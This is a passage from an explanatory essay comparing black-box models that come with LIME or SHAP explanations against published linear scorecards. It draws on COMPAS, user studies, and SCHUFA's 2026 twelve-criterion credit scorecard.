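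LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a black box's output for one applicant by fitting a linear formula that approximates the black box for similar people. The software generates a few thousand variations of the applicant, with different grades, attendance and so on, and runs the black box on each. It then fits the formula to the results, counting variations more heavily the more they resemble the applicant. The formula's weights are the explanation.

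Suppose the college from the earlier examples uses a black box that gives students an 85% chance of finishing if they have both good grades and good attendance, and 45% otherwise. It funds everyone with a chance of at least 50%. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting linear formula starts at 35% and adds 20 points for good grades and 20 for good attendance:

| Grades | Attendance | Black box | Linear approximation |
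|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 85% | 75% |
| Good | Poor | 45% | 55% |
| Poor | Good | 45% | 55% |
| Poor | Poor | 45% | 35% |

The approximation gets the decision wrong for everyone with one strength and one weakness. A refused student with good grades and poor attendance would calculate a total of 55%, which should be enough for the bursary. A student with poor grades and poor attendance would wrongly conclude that better grades alone would win it.

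Giving more weight to similar cases improves the formula only for cases close to the one being explained. Suppose a combination's weight is halved for each feature in which it differs from the student with good grades and poor attendance. The formula then gives that student 49%, which is on the right side of the threshold, but it gives a student with poor grades and good attendance 63% instead of 45%.

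SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction. If the four groups of students are equally large, the average prediction is 55%. For the same student with good grades and poor attendance, someone who knew only the grades would expect 65%, because half of the students with good grades also have good attendance. Grades therefore add 10 points, and learning about the attendance then lowers the prediction by 20 points, to 45%. In the other order, poor attendance subtracts 10 points and good grades then add nothing. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives +5 points for grades and −15 for attendance.

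These values add up to the black box's own prediction (55 + 5 − 15 = 45), so unlike LIME's formula, they cannot contradict the decision. People can still misread them as weights. This student's value for attendance is −15, but better attendance would raise the prediction by 40 points. A student with poor grades and poor attendance gets −5 for each, although improving only one of them would not change the prediction.

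With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S of other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. With 20 features there are 524,288 such sets for each feature, so the software usually samples some of them. It fills in the "unknown" features with values from a background group of past people, often about 100.

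For a linear score, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If the average applicant to the college had failed half a course, the bursary formula's 4-point deduction for one failed course would appear as −2, which is harder to use than the weight in the published formula.

### COMPAS and the ProPublica regression

Rudin's main example of an explanation that misled people concerns COMPAS, a score that courts across the United States use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale from 1 to 10. Its developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the weights secret.

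COMPAS may be a linear rule. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) quotes the documented formula for its violent crime score. The formula adds weighted scores for history of violence, work and education, and history of breaking conditions, and subtracts weighted terms for current age and age at first arrest. Staff collect the information with a 137-item questionnaire, but equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items record a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. If equivant published the weights, Rudin would count COMPAS as an interpretable model.

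In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters fitted a regression that predicted the scores from race, age, criminal history and other facts. Race had a large weight, and they concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants even after allowing for age and criminal history. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the statistics were faulty and did not show that COMPAS itself was biased.

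The third step of Rudin's argument is that the regression was an approximation of COMPAS, so its weights need not correspond to anything in COMPAS itself. A model that uses only age and criminal history will give different average scores to two racial groups if the groups differ in age and criminal history. An approximation that uses race can then reproduce many of the model's results, even though the model never used race.

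Rudin, Wang and Coker tested ProPublica's assumption that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, as the documentation implies. People with no criminal record whose current arrest is their first should have the lowest possible score for their age, so under a linear formula those scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, the lowest general risk scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

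A straight line through such a curve underestimates the scores of the youngest defendants. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average than white ones, so some of the shortfall could appear in the regression as an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues reran ProPublica's regression, they also found a large weight for race. But after they subtracted the curved effect of age, more flexible models predicted the rest of the score almost as well without race as with it.

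They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for. That conclusion also rests on approximations. They had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, and they fitted the age curve for general risk to only 100 people. Adding race did slightly reduce the prediction error in every type of model they tried. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their reconstruction. Neither ProPublica's regression nor the reconstruction could settle how COMPAS works.

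### When an explanation need not match the model

ProPublica also compared how often COMPAS wrongly rated Black and white defendants as high risk. This comparison used only the scores and later arrests, so it needed no approximation of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues dispute what those rates show about fairness, but anyone with the records can calculate them. Similarly, an auditor can use outcomes to check whether a lender refuses one group more often, or makes more mistakes about it, without knowing the formula. But the outcomes don't show why a particular applicant was refused.

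The first step of the argument also does not apply to some explanations, because they do not imitate the model. "The model does not receive your postcode" and "with one missed payment fewer, the bank would have accepted you" can both be completely true without telling anyone how to predict the next decision. The bank can check the second statement by running the model again. Rudin accepts that such statements can be correct, but doubts that one is enough, because several different changes might reverse the decision and the bank does not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

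Philosophers have defended even inexact explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientific models, which help people understand the world even though they leave things out, provided that users know where the simplifications are. It adds that interpretable models simplify too, since no scorecard captures everything that determines whether someone repays a loan.

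This defence works better for a scientist than for a refused applicant. A scorecard may describe borrowers crudely, but it is the exact rule the bank used to decide. If its 4-point deduction for a missed payment is unreasonable, the applicant can object to the rule that caused the refusal. An applicant who objects to a weight in a LIME formula may be objecting to something the black box never used. The defence also assumes that users know where the explanation differs from the model, which Rudin denies in her second step.

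*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a faithful description of a reliable model can help people grasp which features the model uses and how they are connected, but cannot give them an explanatory understanding of it. Readers cannot easily tell from a description alone whether it is faithful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) mentions a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models.

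### Turning explanations into predictors

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much of a black box an explanation conveys. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to predict with it. They trained four types of black box on 13 public data sets, with 20 random splits of each, and explained the models' predictions with LIME, SHAP and two other methods. For each feature, they averaged the explanations of predictions for many people into a curve showing how much each value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction. To predict for a new person, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers up, with no further fitting.

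They first compared these predictors with the black boxes they came from. On new cases, the SHAP curves reproduced 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, and the LIME curves reproduced 54%. The LIME curves were mostly too flat, and rescaling each one raised this to 76%. Shuffling the values within the curves made the predictions worse than guessing the average, so the scores depended on the content of the explanations.

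They then compared everything with the true outcomes, on the eight data sets where these were yes-or-no:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average | 91.7% |
| Additive model, one fitted curve per feature | 90.0% |
| Predictor built from SHAP | 89.5% |
| Linear model on the raw features | 88.3% |
| Predictor built from LIME | 84.5% |

Selbæk and Hammer think this is some evidence against Rudin's position. The black boxes were the most accurate, and the SHAP curves carried nearly as much information about the outcome as the best additive model, which they treat as the interpretable alternative. An institution that combines a black box with explanations therefore keeps the extra accuracy and gives up little of what an interpretable model would show. They add that fidelity scores cannot settle questions such as whether people can contest a decision.

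The same results can also be read less favourably. The SHAP predictor makes no decisions, so its accuracy about the world matters less to a refused applicant than how closely it matches the black box, and it failed to capture a fifth of the variation in the black box's output. An institution that used the additive model instead would have an AUC 1.7 points lower, but its explanations would match its decisions exactly.

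One of Selbæk and Hammer's theorems explains the mismatch. A partial dependence curve gives, for each value of a feature, the model's average prediction if everyone had that value. If the features are independent, adding up these curves gives the best additive summary of any model. The summary misses interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the college example, the method gives exactly the linear approximation in the table of grades and attendance. That approximation captures two thirds of the variation in the black box's predictions but gets two of the four decisions wrong.

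Selbæk and Hammer also attribute the black boxes' advantage over the additive model to interactions. The bank would therefore be choosing the black box for its interactions, which additive explanations leave out.

The averaging makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SHAP, since one person's SHAP values always add up to that person's prediction. The 80% measures how well the values work as a general description, which is what an applicant needs to predict a different case. The data sets, which include spam, wine quality and heart disease, are also not closely related to the decisions at issue here. Selbæk and Hammer left out their credit data because most of its columns had only two values, which makes the curves uninformative.

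### Explanations that disagree

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same neural network and the same loan applicant, whom the network rated a bad risk with high confidence. One run gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main reasons. The other gave savings, the state of the current account and credit history. The reasons differed because the software drew a new random background sample for each run.

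Such complete reversals seem to be unusual on those German credit data, where the same feature came first in 96–97% of runs. But on a larger credit data set, two runs of the same method put different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. Both results are for a neural network with a background of 100 people. A larger background should help, but even with 100, explaining 9,000 people once took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Summarising the background into typical cases made the runs agree much better, but the top three features then often differed from those SHAP gave with all the training data.

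LIME and SHAP can also disagree with each other. In a credit risk test in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), they shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities, so this disagreement does not prove either LIME or SHAP wrong. For the student with good grades and poor attendance, LIME gave weights of 20 and 20 and SHAP gave values of +5 and −15, and both followed their own definitions correctly. But a refused applicant usually sees only one method's list and isn't told what another method would have produced.

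The reasons also depend on which model the institution chose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same person, across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of cases, the two models differed in at least one of their three most important features under SHAP, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Most of these disagreements reflected real differences in how the models used the features. Two scorecards with different weights can also lead to the same person being refused for different reasons, but a published scorecard at least shows correctly which reasons applied.

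### Explanations that someone can manipulate

An institution can change an explanation without changing the model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, replaced exact ages with age bands before running SHAP. For one person in an income data set, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, though the model and its decision stayed the same. In some cases age moved by up to 20 places. Merging racial categories could bring the apparent importance of race close to zero. A lender worried about a lawsuit could try several ordinary ways of recording age and keep the most convenient explanation.

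In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) repeated the age test on 120 people with a random forest and found a more limited effect. Depending on the age bands, 45–94% of people kept the same decision while their SHAP value for age changed by more than rerunning SHAP would normally produce. But the ranking of features hardly moved, and the top three typically stayed the same. Patel also shows that grouping ages for SHAP slightly changes the model's inputs, so part of the change reflects the model's response to those new inputs. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when rerun on the same person.

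LIME and SHAP test a model on combinations of features that rarely occur in real life, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A dishonest designer can build a model that recognises these artificial cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes an attack of this kind in which both methods consistently made a discriminatory model look fair. It also cites a proof that an institution can hide unfairness even when its predictions are public, if auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

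Auditors have some defence against this attack. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated it and tested a method called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. However, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that nobody can rule out such manipulation in general. An applicant who has only a refusal letter cannot run these tests, so Rudin's second step is stronger for applicants than for auditors with access to the model.

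### Who would have to prove it

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that case could count as false advertising. Since Rudin also calls secret models black boxes, the rule would cover a simple formula that a company refuses to publish. Developers could receive a lump sum for an interpretable model instead of licence fees, and the model would then be public. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

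Companies that make and sell black boxes would have to prove that no equally good transparent model exists, which is practically impossible. Even a certificate of optimality covers only scorecards of a certain size built from certain features, and a better interpretable model might use other features or take another form. A company could show at most that it had searched, and it would have little reason to search hard. Rudin describes a similar problem in machine-learning research, where researchers have an incentive to tune competing methods less carefully than their own.

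If critics had to produce the better model instead, they would need the company's data. They had some for COMPAS because ProPublica had published the Broward County records. The program CORELS found three conditions that predict arrests there about as well as COMPAS does: being a man aged 18 to 20, being aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or having more than three earlier offences. Outsiders rarely have comparable records from a bank or a welfare agency.

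A regulator would also have to define "the same level of performance". The black boxes lead by 1.7 points of AUC in Selbæk and Hammer's results, so a strict reading would permit them, while a tolerance of two points would ban them. The reporting duty avoids a fixed threshold, but somebody independent would still have to check the reported figures.

One way to share the burden is for an independent body to hold back some of the records and test everyone's models on them. The credit-scoring company FICO came fairly close to this in a 2018 competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, the black boxes did no better than interpretable models, and an additive model won the FICO Recognition Prize.

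## When people can and cannot read a linear formula

Rudin argues against black-box models on the assumption that people can follow the models that replace them. That is plausible for a three-line bursary formula, but a lender's formula may have hundreds of lines, and even a short formula can mislead readers.

### What it means to understand a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers call linear models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguishes three meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the method that fitted it, for example well enough to prove that the method will reach a single best set of weights.

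If a lender's linear rule has 300 features and each takes ten seconds to calculate, an applicant would need 50 minutes to work out the score, and one arithmetic error would make it wrong. Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier to work through than a linear model of this size.

Individual lines of a long rule may still be readable. Sokol and Vogt (2023) note in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that a reader can study a few features of a linear model without the rest, because the model simply adds up the contributions of its features. An applicant can look up how many points the rule deducts for a missed payment, but whether that payment led to the refusal depends on the other 299 lines.

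Heavily processed features make even a single term of a linear formula hard to read. Lipton observes that linear models often need such features to predict as well as neural networks, so a designer who adds them for accuracy may lose the readability that was the reason for choosing a linear rule. A formula with many features, or heavily processed ones, still has algorithmic transparency, but this mostly helps auditors, who can rerun the regression on the same records and check that the weights match.

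*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) presents a formula for predicting loan defaults that raises 42 features to different powers and multiplies the results, which is equivalent to a linear rule in the features' logarithms. The whole formula is visible, but few people could make sense of it. In the paper's tests on four financial data sets, dropping the weakest features barely reduced accuracy. However, versions simplified further could still predict well but rank people differently from the full formula. A bank that shortens its formula should therefore also use the short version to make decisions. If it publishes seven features but decides with 42, applicants can read only an approximation of the rule applied to them.

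### Weights with surprising signs

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's distinctions and counts linear models as decomposable, because the size and sign of a weight "directly indicate contribution". Reading weights this way can be badly misleading when two features measure almost the same thing.

Imagine that the college records each student's average over all courses and also the average over compulsory courses. A regression gives the first a weight of +5 and the second a weight of −4. A student who reads this would conclude that the college penalises good marks in compulsory courses. But the two averages are nearly equal for most students, and someone who raises both by one point gains 5 − 4 = 1 point. For these students, the formula gives the same totals as one that adds half of each average:

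| All courses | Compulsory courses | Score with +5 and −4 | Score with +0.5 and +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 8.0 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 8.15 |
| 8.3 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 8.15 |

Weights of +1 and 0, or −3 and +4, would also give the same totals in the first two rows. The data provide little basis for choosing between these pairs, so a regression on next year's records could easily produce a different one. If the two averages were always equal, no single set of weights would be best.

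The −4 still matters for unusual students. The students in the last two rows have the same two marks in reverse, and the fitted formula puts them 2.7 points apart, which is more than the gap between a student with 7s throughout and one with 9s. So the student who complains about a penalty is right about the arithmetic but misinterprets it, because the college's records don't show that students with good marks in compulsory courses do worse.

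*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) constructs a similar case, in which a formula estimates children's ages from height and body weight. Height and body weight both rise with age and have a correlation of 0.9. Yet when both are standardised, the best formula multiplies height by +2.12 and body weight by −0.94, because a child who is heavy for a given height tends to be younger. The full formula has a mean squared error of 0.25. Someone who guessed ages from the body weight term alone would have an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from giving every child the average age.

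Government records contain many overlapping features. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) mentions counts of a person's jail bookings over the past six months, twelve months and five years. A booking last month raises all three counts, so its effect on a linear score is the sum of three weights, one or two of which could be negative.

A designer can drop one of the overlapping features, merge them, or fix the signs in advance, as Dawes did with random weights. This sometimes reduces accuracy. In the example with children's ages, the best formula using height alone has an error of about 0.42 instead of 0.25, so the strange negative weight was useful.

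### Weights and causes

A weight with the expected sign can mislead people too. The bursary formula gives 2 points per attendance decile, so a student who moves up two deciles gains 4 points, but may be no more likely to finish the course. Perhaps motivated students both attend more and finish more often. If so, making everyone sign in each morning might improve attendance without producing more graduates.

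In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so a model that leaves out their vulnerability can make the vaccine look harmful.

Such a mistake is dangerous if an institution acts on it. Lipton describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less of that treatment. A doctor reading a list of weights could notice the odd entry for asthma, but would need medical knowledge to see what was wrong with it. Amarasinghe and colleagues likewise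 want domain experts to help identify which factors in a score could be causes before an agency uses them to choose a form of help.

### Readable sums of unreadable inputs

Suppose an employer gives each applicant 2 points per year of relevant experience plus 3 times a language model's rating of the CV, from 1 to 10. This is a linear rule with two features, and anyone can do the sum. But the rating contributes up to 30 points, and an applicant rated 6 cannot work out why they weren't rated 7.

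Lipton's decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret, so it excludes rules like this. Sokol and Vogt make the same point about linear models built on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or an image. Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example from a system that flags police officers at risk of misconduct. A senior officer can interpret "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data". A principal component is itself a weighted sum, so the designer could multiply it out and publish a longer rule in the original features, which nobody can do with a language model's rating.

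In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested a rule of this kind on synthetic answers to job interview questions. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. An average of at least 3.0 advanced the candidate, an average of 1.5 or less led to rejection, and anything in between left the decision open. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 3 would advance a candidate, but ratings of 3, 3 and 2 would leave the decision open.

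Each answer came in three wordings. In an early round of the study, the three wordings in 27 sets appeared to have the same content and to deserve the same result. The rule gave all three the same recommendation in 23 of these sets. In the other four, the recommendation changed with the wording, which nobody could have predicted from the formula. In another version of the system, the language model had to quote the passages behind its judgements, and a program checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. Only 6 of 648 judgements failed this check, but a quotation can appear in the answer without supporting the judgement.

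School grades also depend on judgements that nobody can fully reconstruct, and Lipton notes that human decisions are not transparent in any of the three senses. The difference is partly a matter of degree. A student can usually see the marked exam, compare it with a classmate's and ask the teacher about it.

### The apartment experiments

The best-known experiments on whether people can use a short linear formula are by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and asked them to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's prediction. In the first three experiments, the model had either two features or eight. The simpler one was

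price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers rounded the predictions and chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same figure, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Another 252 people estimated the prices without a model. Of the 998, those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, followed by those who saw no formula and then those who saw the eight-feature formula.

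Seeing the simple formula did not help people use the model better. Their estimates were as far from the model's predictions as the estimates of people given the eight-feature black box. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so most of them would have done better to copy its predictions.

The study also included two apartments that the formula overvalued. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature formula priced at $1,516,000. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this figure than people with a black box. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature formula priced at $1,190,000. People without a model estimated its price most accurately, and people who saw a formula did worse than people with a black box.

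A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a notice whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no notice, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. The notice almost eliminated this difference. The numbers seem to have distracted people from the apartment itself.

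These results are most relevant to a loan officer or judge who uses a score as advice. A refused applicant mainly needs to calculate the score, and a short formula clearly helped participants do that. Participants received a flat fee, so careful arithmetic earned them nothing extra, whereas an applicant has a strong reason to calculate carefully. The eight-feature formula may have been unusually confusing because it gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

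The visible weights did help the researchers, who could see that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms and chose the unusual apartments for that reason. An auditor with time to study a formula could find weaknesses in the same way, even if someone handling one case after another would miss them.

### Predicting failing students and house prices

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school workers saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, and the property workers saw models that predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one black-box model (a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations) and one interpretable model (a linear formula with its cut-off, or a decision tree). Everyone also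 learned how important each feature was overall. For each model, participants predicted its output for one case and named its most important feature.

People did no better on either task with the interpretable models as a group than with the black boxes. The linear formula was among the best models for naming the most important feature but relatively poor for predicting the output. Of the 77 school workers who saw the formula, 41 reported being confused, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the black box without explanations. Overall, Bell and colleagues report in one place that people found the interpretable models significantly more confusing, but in another that there was no significant difference on any measure.

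A black box without explanations gives people little that could confuse them. Participants could also predict its output fairly well from common sense, because a teacher has a good idea of which students are likely to fail and the question had only two possible answers. Bell and colleagues compare this to using a television without knowing how it works. That level of understanding may be enough for a school administrator deciding who gets extra tutoring. A student who wants to dispute the decision would need to know which factors the model used, and the study did not test for that knowledge.

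### User studies from 2026

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared linear weights with decision trees in a study of 340 people. Participants saw six facts about a wine or a mushroom and predicted how a neural network would classify it. Weights helped most with the wines, where the features worked roughly linearly, and trees helped most with the mushrooms. People found trees harder to use from memory than with the tree in front of them, but this was not true of weights. The weights came from a logistic regression that imitated the network, so participants were reading an explanation of a black box. A published linear rule should be easier to use, because doing the sum correctly always gives the rule's decision.

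In a second task, participants had to find the smallest change to one fact that would alter the network's classification. They did worse at this than at predicting its output. This is a problem for refused applicants, who often want to know what change would get them accepted. With the original bursary formula, an applicant who is one point short and gets 3 points per grade needs a third of a grade more. The calculation is short, but it requires working backwards from the threshold.

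When reasoning with weights, some people in the study multiplied and added roughly in their heads, while others looked for the most influential features. Rough calculation worked less well when the values were larger, which is a reason to use small whole numbers or print the finished sum in the decision letter.

Lumadjeng and colleagues asked finance professionals and AI researchers to assess their 42-feature formula and simpler versions of it. The participants found the simpler versions more readable, but which of these they preferred varied by profession. An institution that tests a scorecard only on its own analysts may therefore choose a format that suits few applicants.

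### What makes a formula readable

The number of features matters most when people have to work out a score. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. It also cites work by Bansal and colleagues that recommends removing irrelevant features to help people form a better picture of a model. But in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), the number of features made no detectable difference to whether people could tell which of two models was more accurate.

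Features should also come in units that people already use. A student can calculate a score from "3 points per grade", but would need to know the average and spread of everyone's grades if the college wrote "3.6 points per standard deviation" instead. Rossberg (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, had people rate loan features by whether they understood the units and could tell a high value from a low one. A lender could run the same short survey before choosing its features.

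There is less direct evidence about the signs of weights. The apartment experiments only suggest that the negative weight on rooms confused people, because no group saw the same formula without it. Still, a designer can easily check for weights whose sign is the opposite of what readers would expect, and should either remove them or explain which other feature they need to be read together with.

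Finally, applicants need inputs that they can check against their own records. Defendants can check the inputs to the bail scorecard built from age and missed court dates, because they know their age and can compare the missed dates with the court's files. Alsayed's interview rule has only three features, on a simple scale and with the expected signs, but a candidate cannot check any of the ratings.

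## Publishing the formula

The bail scorecard is short enough for mental arithmetic, but defendants can work out their scores only if the court publishes it. An institution that keeps a linear rule secret still gets some benefit from its simplicity, because its own staff can check the sums and notice an odd weight. Outsiders cannot do this. COMPAS, for example, may be a linear rule, but defendants cannot check their scores because its weights are secret.

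An institution can also disclose a rule in part. It can name the features, say whether each one helps or hurts, print the weights, or also release the threshold and the data. Within a few years, Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, went from keeping its formula secret to publishing a table of points. Public bodies in France, Idaho and Houston kept their scores secret until campaigners or courts pressured them.

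### SCHUFA's new scorecard

SCHUFA, a private company, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. About 11,000 companies can query it, according to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), and a poor rating can prevent someone from getting a loan, a phone contract or a flat. SCHUFA had long said that it used logistic regression, so its scores were probably based on a linear formula, but it kept the weights secret.

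In 2022 SCHUFA put a simulator online that covered 1,800 combinations of answers. Its chief executive said this made the principle of the scoring understandable for the first time. SCHUFA conceded that the simulator did not show users their own scores, and the formula stayed secret (Basic Thinking, 2022). Companies were meanwhile buying six different industry scores, and consumers saw a seventh. According to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, this seventh score did not match the ones lenders used.

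On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a single scorecard with twelve features, which it calls criteria. Accounts differ on how many it used before. SCHUFA told the newspaper Hallo Wochenende that the old scores had 100 criteria in total, while Huertas writes of about 250 data attributes. According to a Handelsblatt report carried by BIIA, a trade association, SCHUFA chose the twelve from 250 *possible* criteria. The old scores therefore probably used about 100 features between them, out of 250 available.

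The table gives the points for each criterion, with the example of an invented consumer who has paid every bill and who moved to a new city eight months ago. Most of the rules come from SCHUFA's pages, but those for credit lines and instalment loans come from Jäger.

| Criterion | Range | How the points work | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None 264; just settled 100, after one year 135, after two 152 | None | 264 |
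| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Under three months 0, one year 12, ten years 49, 20 years 69; no contract 18 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Under six months 0, one year 23, five years 59, 15 years 81; no card 24 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Up to seven months 0, then 6; ten years 63, 20 years 94 | Eight months | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | Under one year 0; over two years, or none, 36 | None | 36 |
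| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0–117 | None 117, one 82, two 44, three or more 0 | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | None or one 99, two 71, three 40, four or more 0 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None 66, three or more 0 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan or up to three years 61, over six years 0 | No loan | 61 |
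| Credit status | 0–19 | Instalment loan repaid 19, never had one 9, open or ended badly 0 | Never had one | 9 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | Yes 55, no 0 | No | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Yes 38, no 0 | Yes | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | | 706 |

The best rating class starts at 776 points, according to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, so this consumer is 70 points short. An otherwise identical consumer who had lived at the same address for 20 years would have 794.

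The scorecard is linear in yes-or-no features such as "has been at this address for at least 20 years", not in the years themselves, and the jumps between categories have some odd effects. If the consumer in the example takes out a first credit card, the card criterion drops from 24 points to 0 and the new contract lowers another criterion from 82 to 44, which leaves a total of 644. A year later the card is worth 23 points, still one fewer than having no card. SCHUFA explains that someone without a card poses no credit risk and that a new cardholder has yet to prove reliable. With the scorecard published, people can see the penalty before they apply.

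The table also lets outsiders check some of SCHUFA's claims about its score. The company says inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, half their weight in the old bank score. Outsiders can't check the old figure this way, but the new one is right, because the two inquiry criteria can contribute 117 + 99 = 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6%.

SCHUFA says that people can calculate the score from their own data without statistical expertise, and a free online account shows them their data and an explanation of the score. The claim seems fair for most people, but anyone with an open payment default gets no score, and companies that ask receive a notice of the default instead. SCHUFA also says that a debt collector's inquiry lowers the score for twelve months, but its description of the criterion does not give the number of points.

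Incorrect lists of the criteria still circulate, even though SCHUFA has published them. Huertas, writing for the law firm PwC Legal, includes the consumer's age and the number of phone contracts among the twelve criteria. Neither appears in SCHUFA's own descriptions, and the company says it does not use age.

### Accuracy and uptake

SCHUFA says that the new score predicts defaults very well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. Huertas repeats the claim, but neither gives figures. Comparing the AUC of the old and new scores on the same people would show how much accuracy, if any, SCHUFA lost by dropping most of its features. Lenders that ran the tests presumably know this, but consumers cannot check it.

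The company did report that 83% of consumers stayed in the same rating class, 9% rose and 8% fell, mostly from "excellent" to "good". These figures show that the two systems usually agree, but not which one is right when they disagree. If these percentages hold for everyone on file, more than five million people moved to a lower class.

Many companies still use the old scores. SCHUFA reports that about a quarter of the firms that had bought industry scores were using the new one at launch, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need approval from their supervisors to switch, and the transition runs until the end of 2028.

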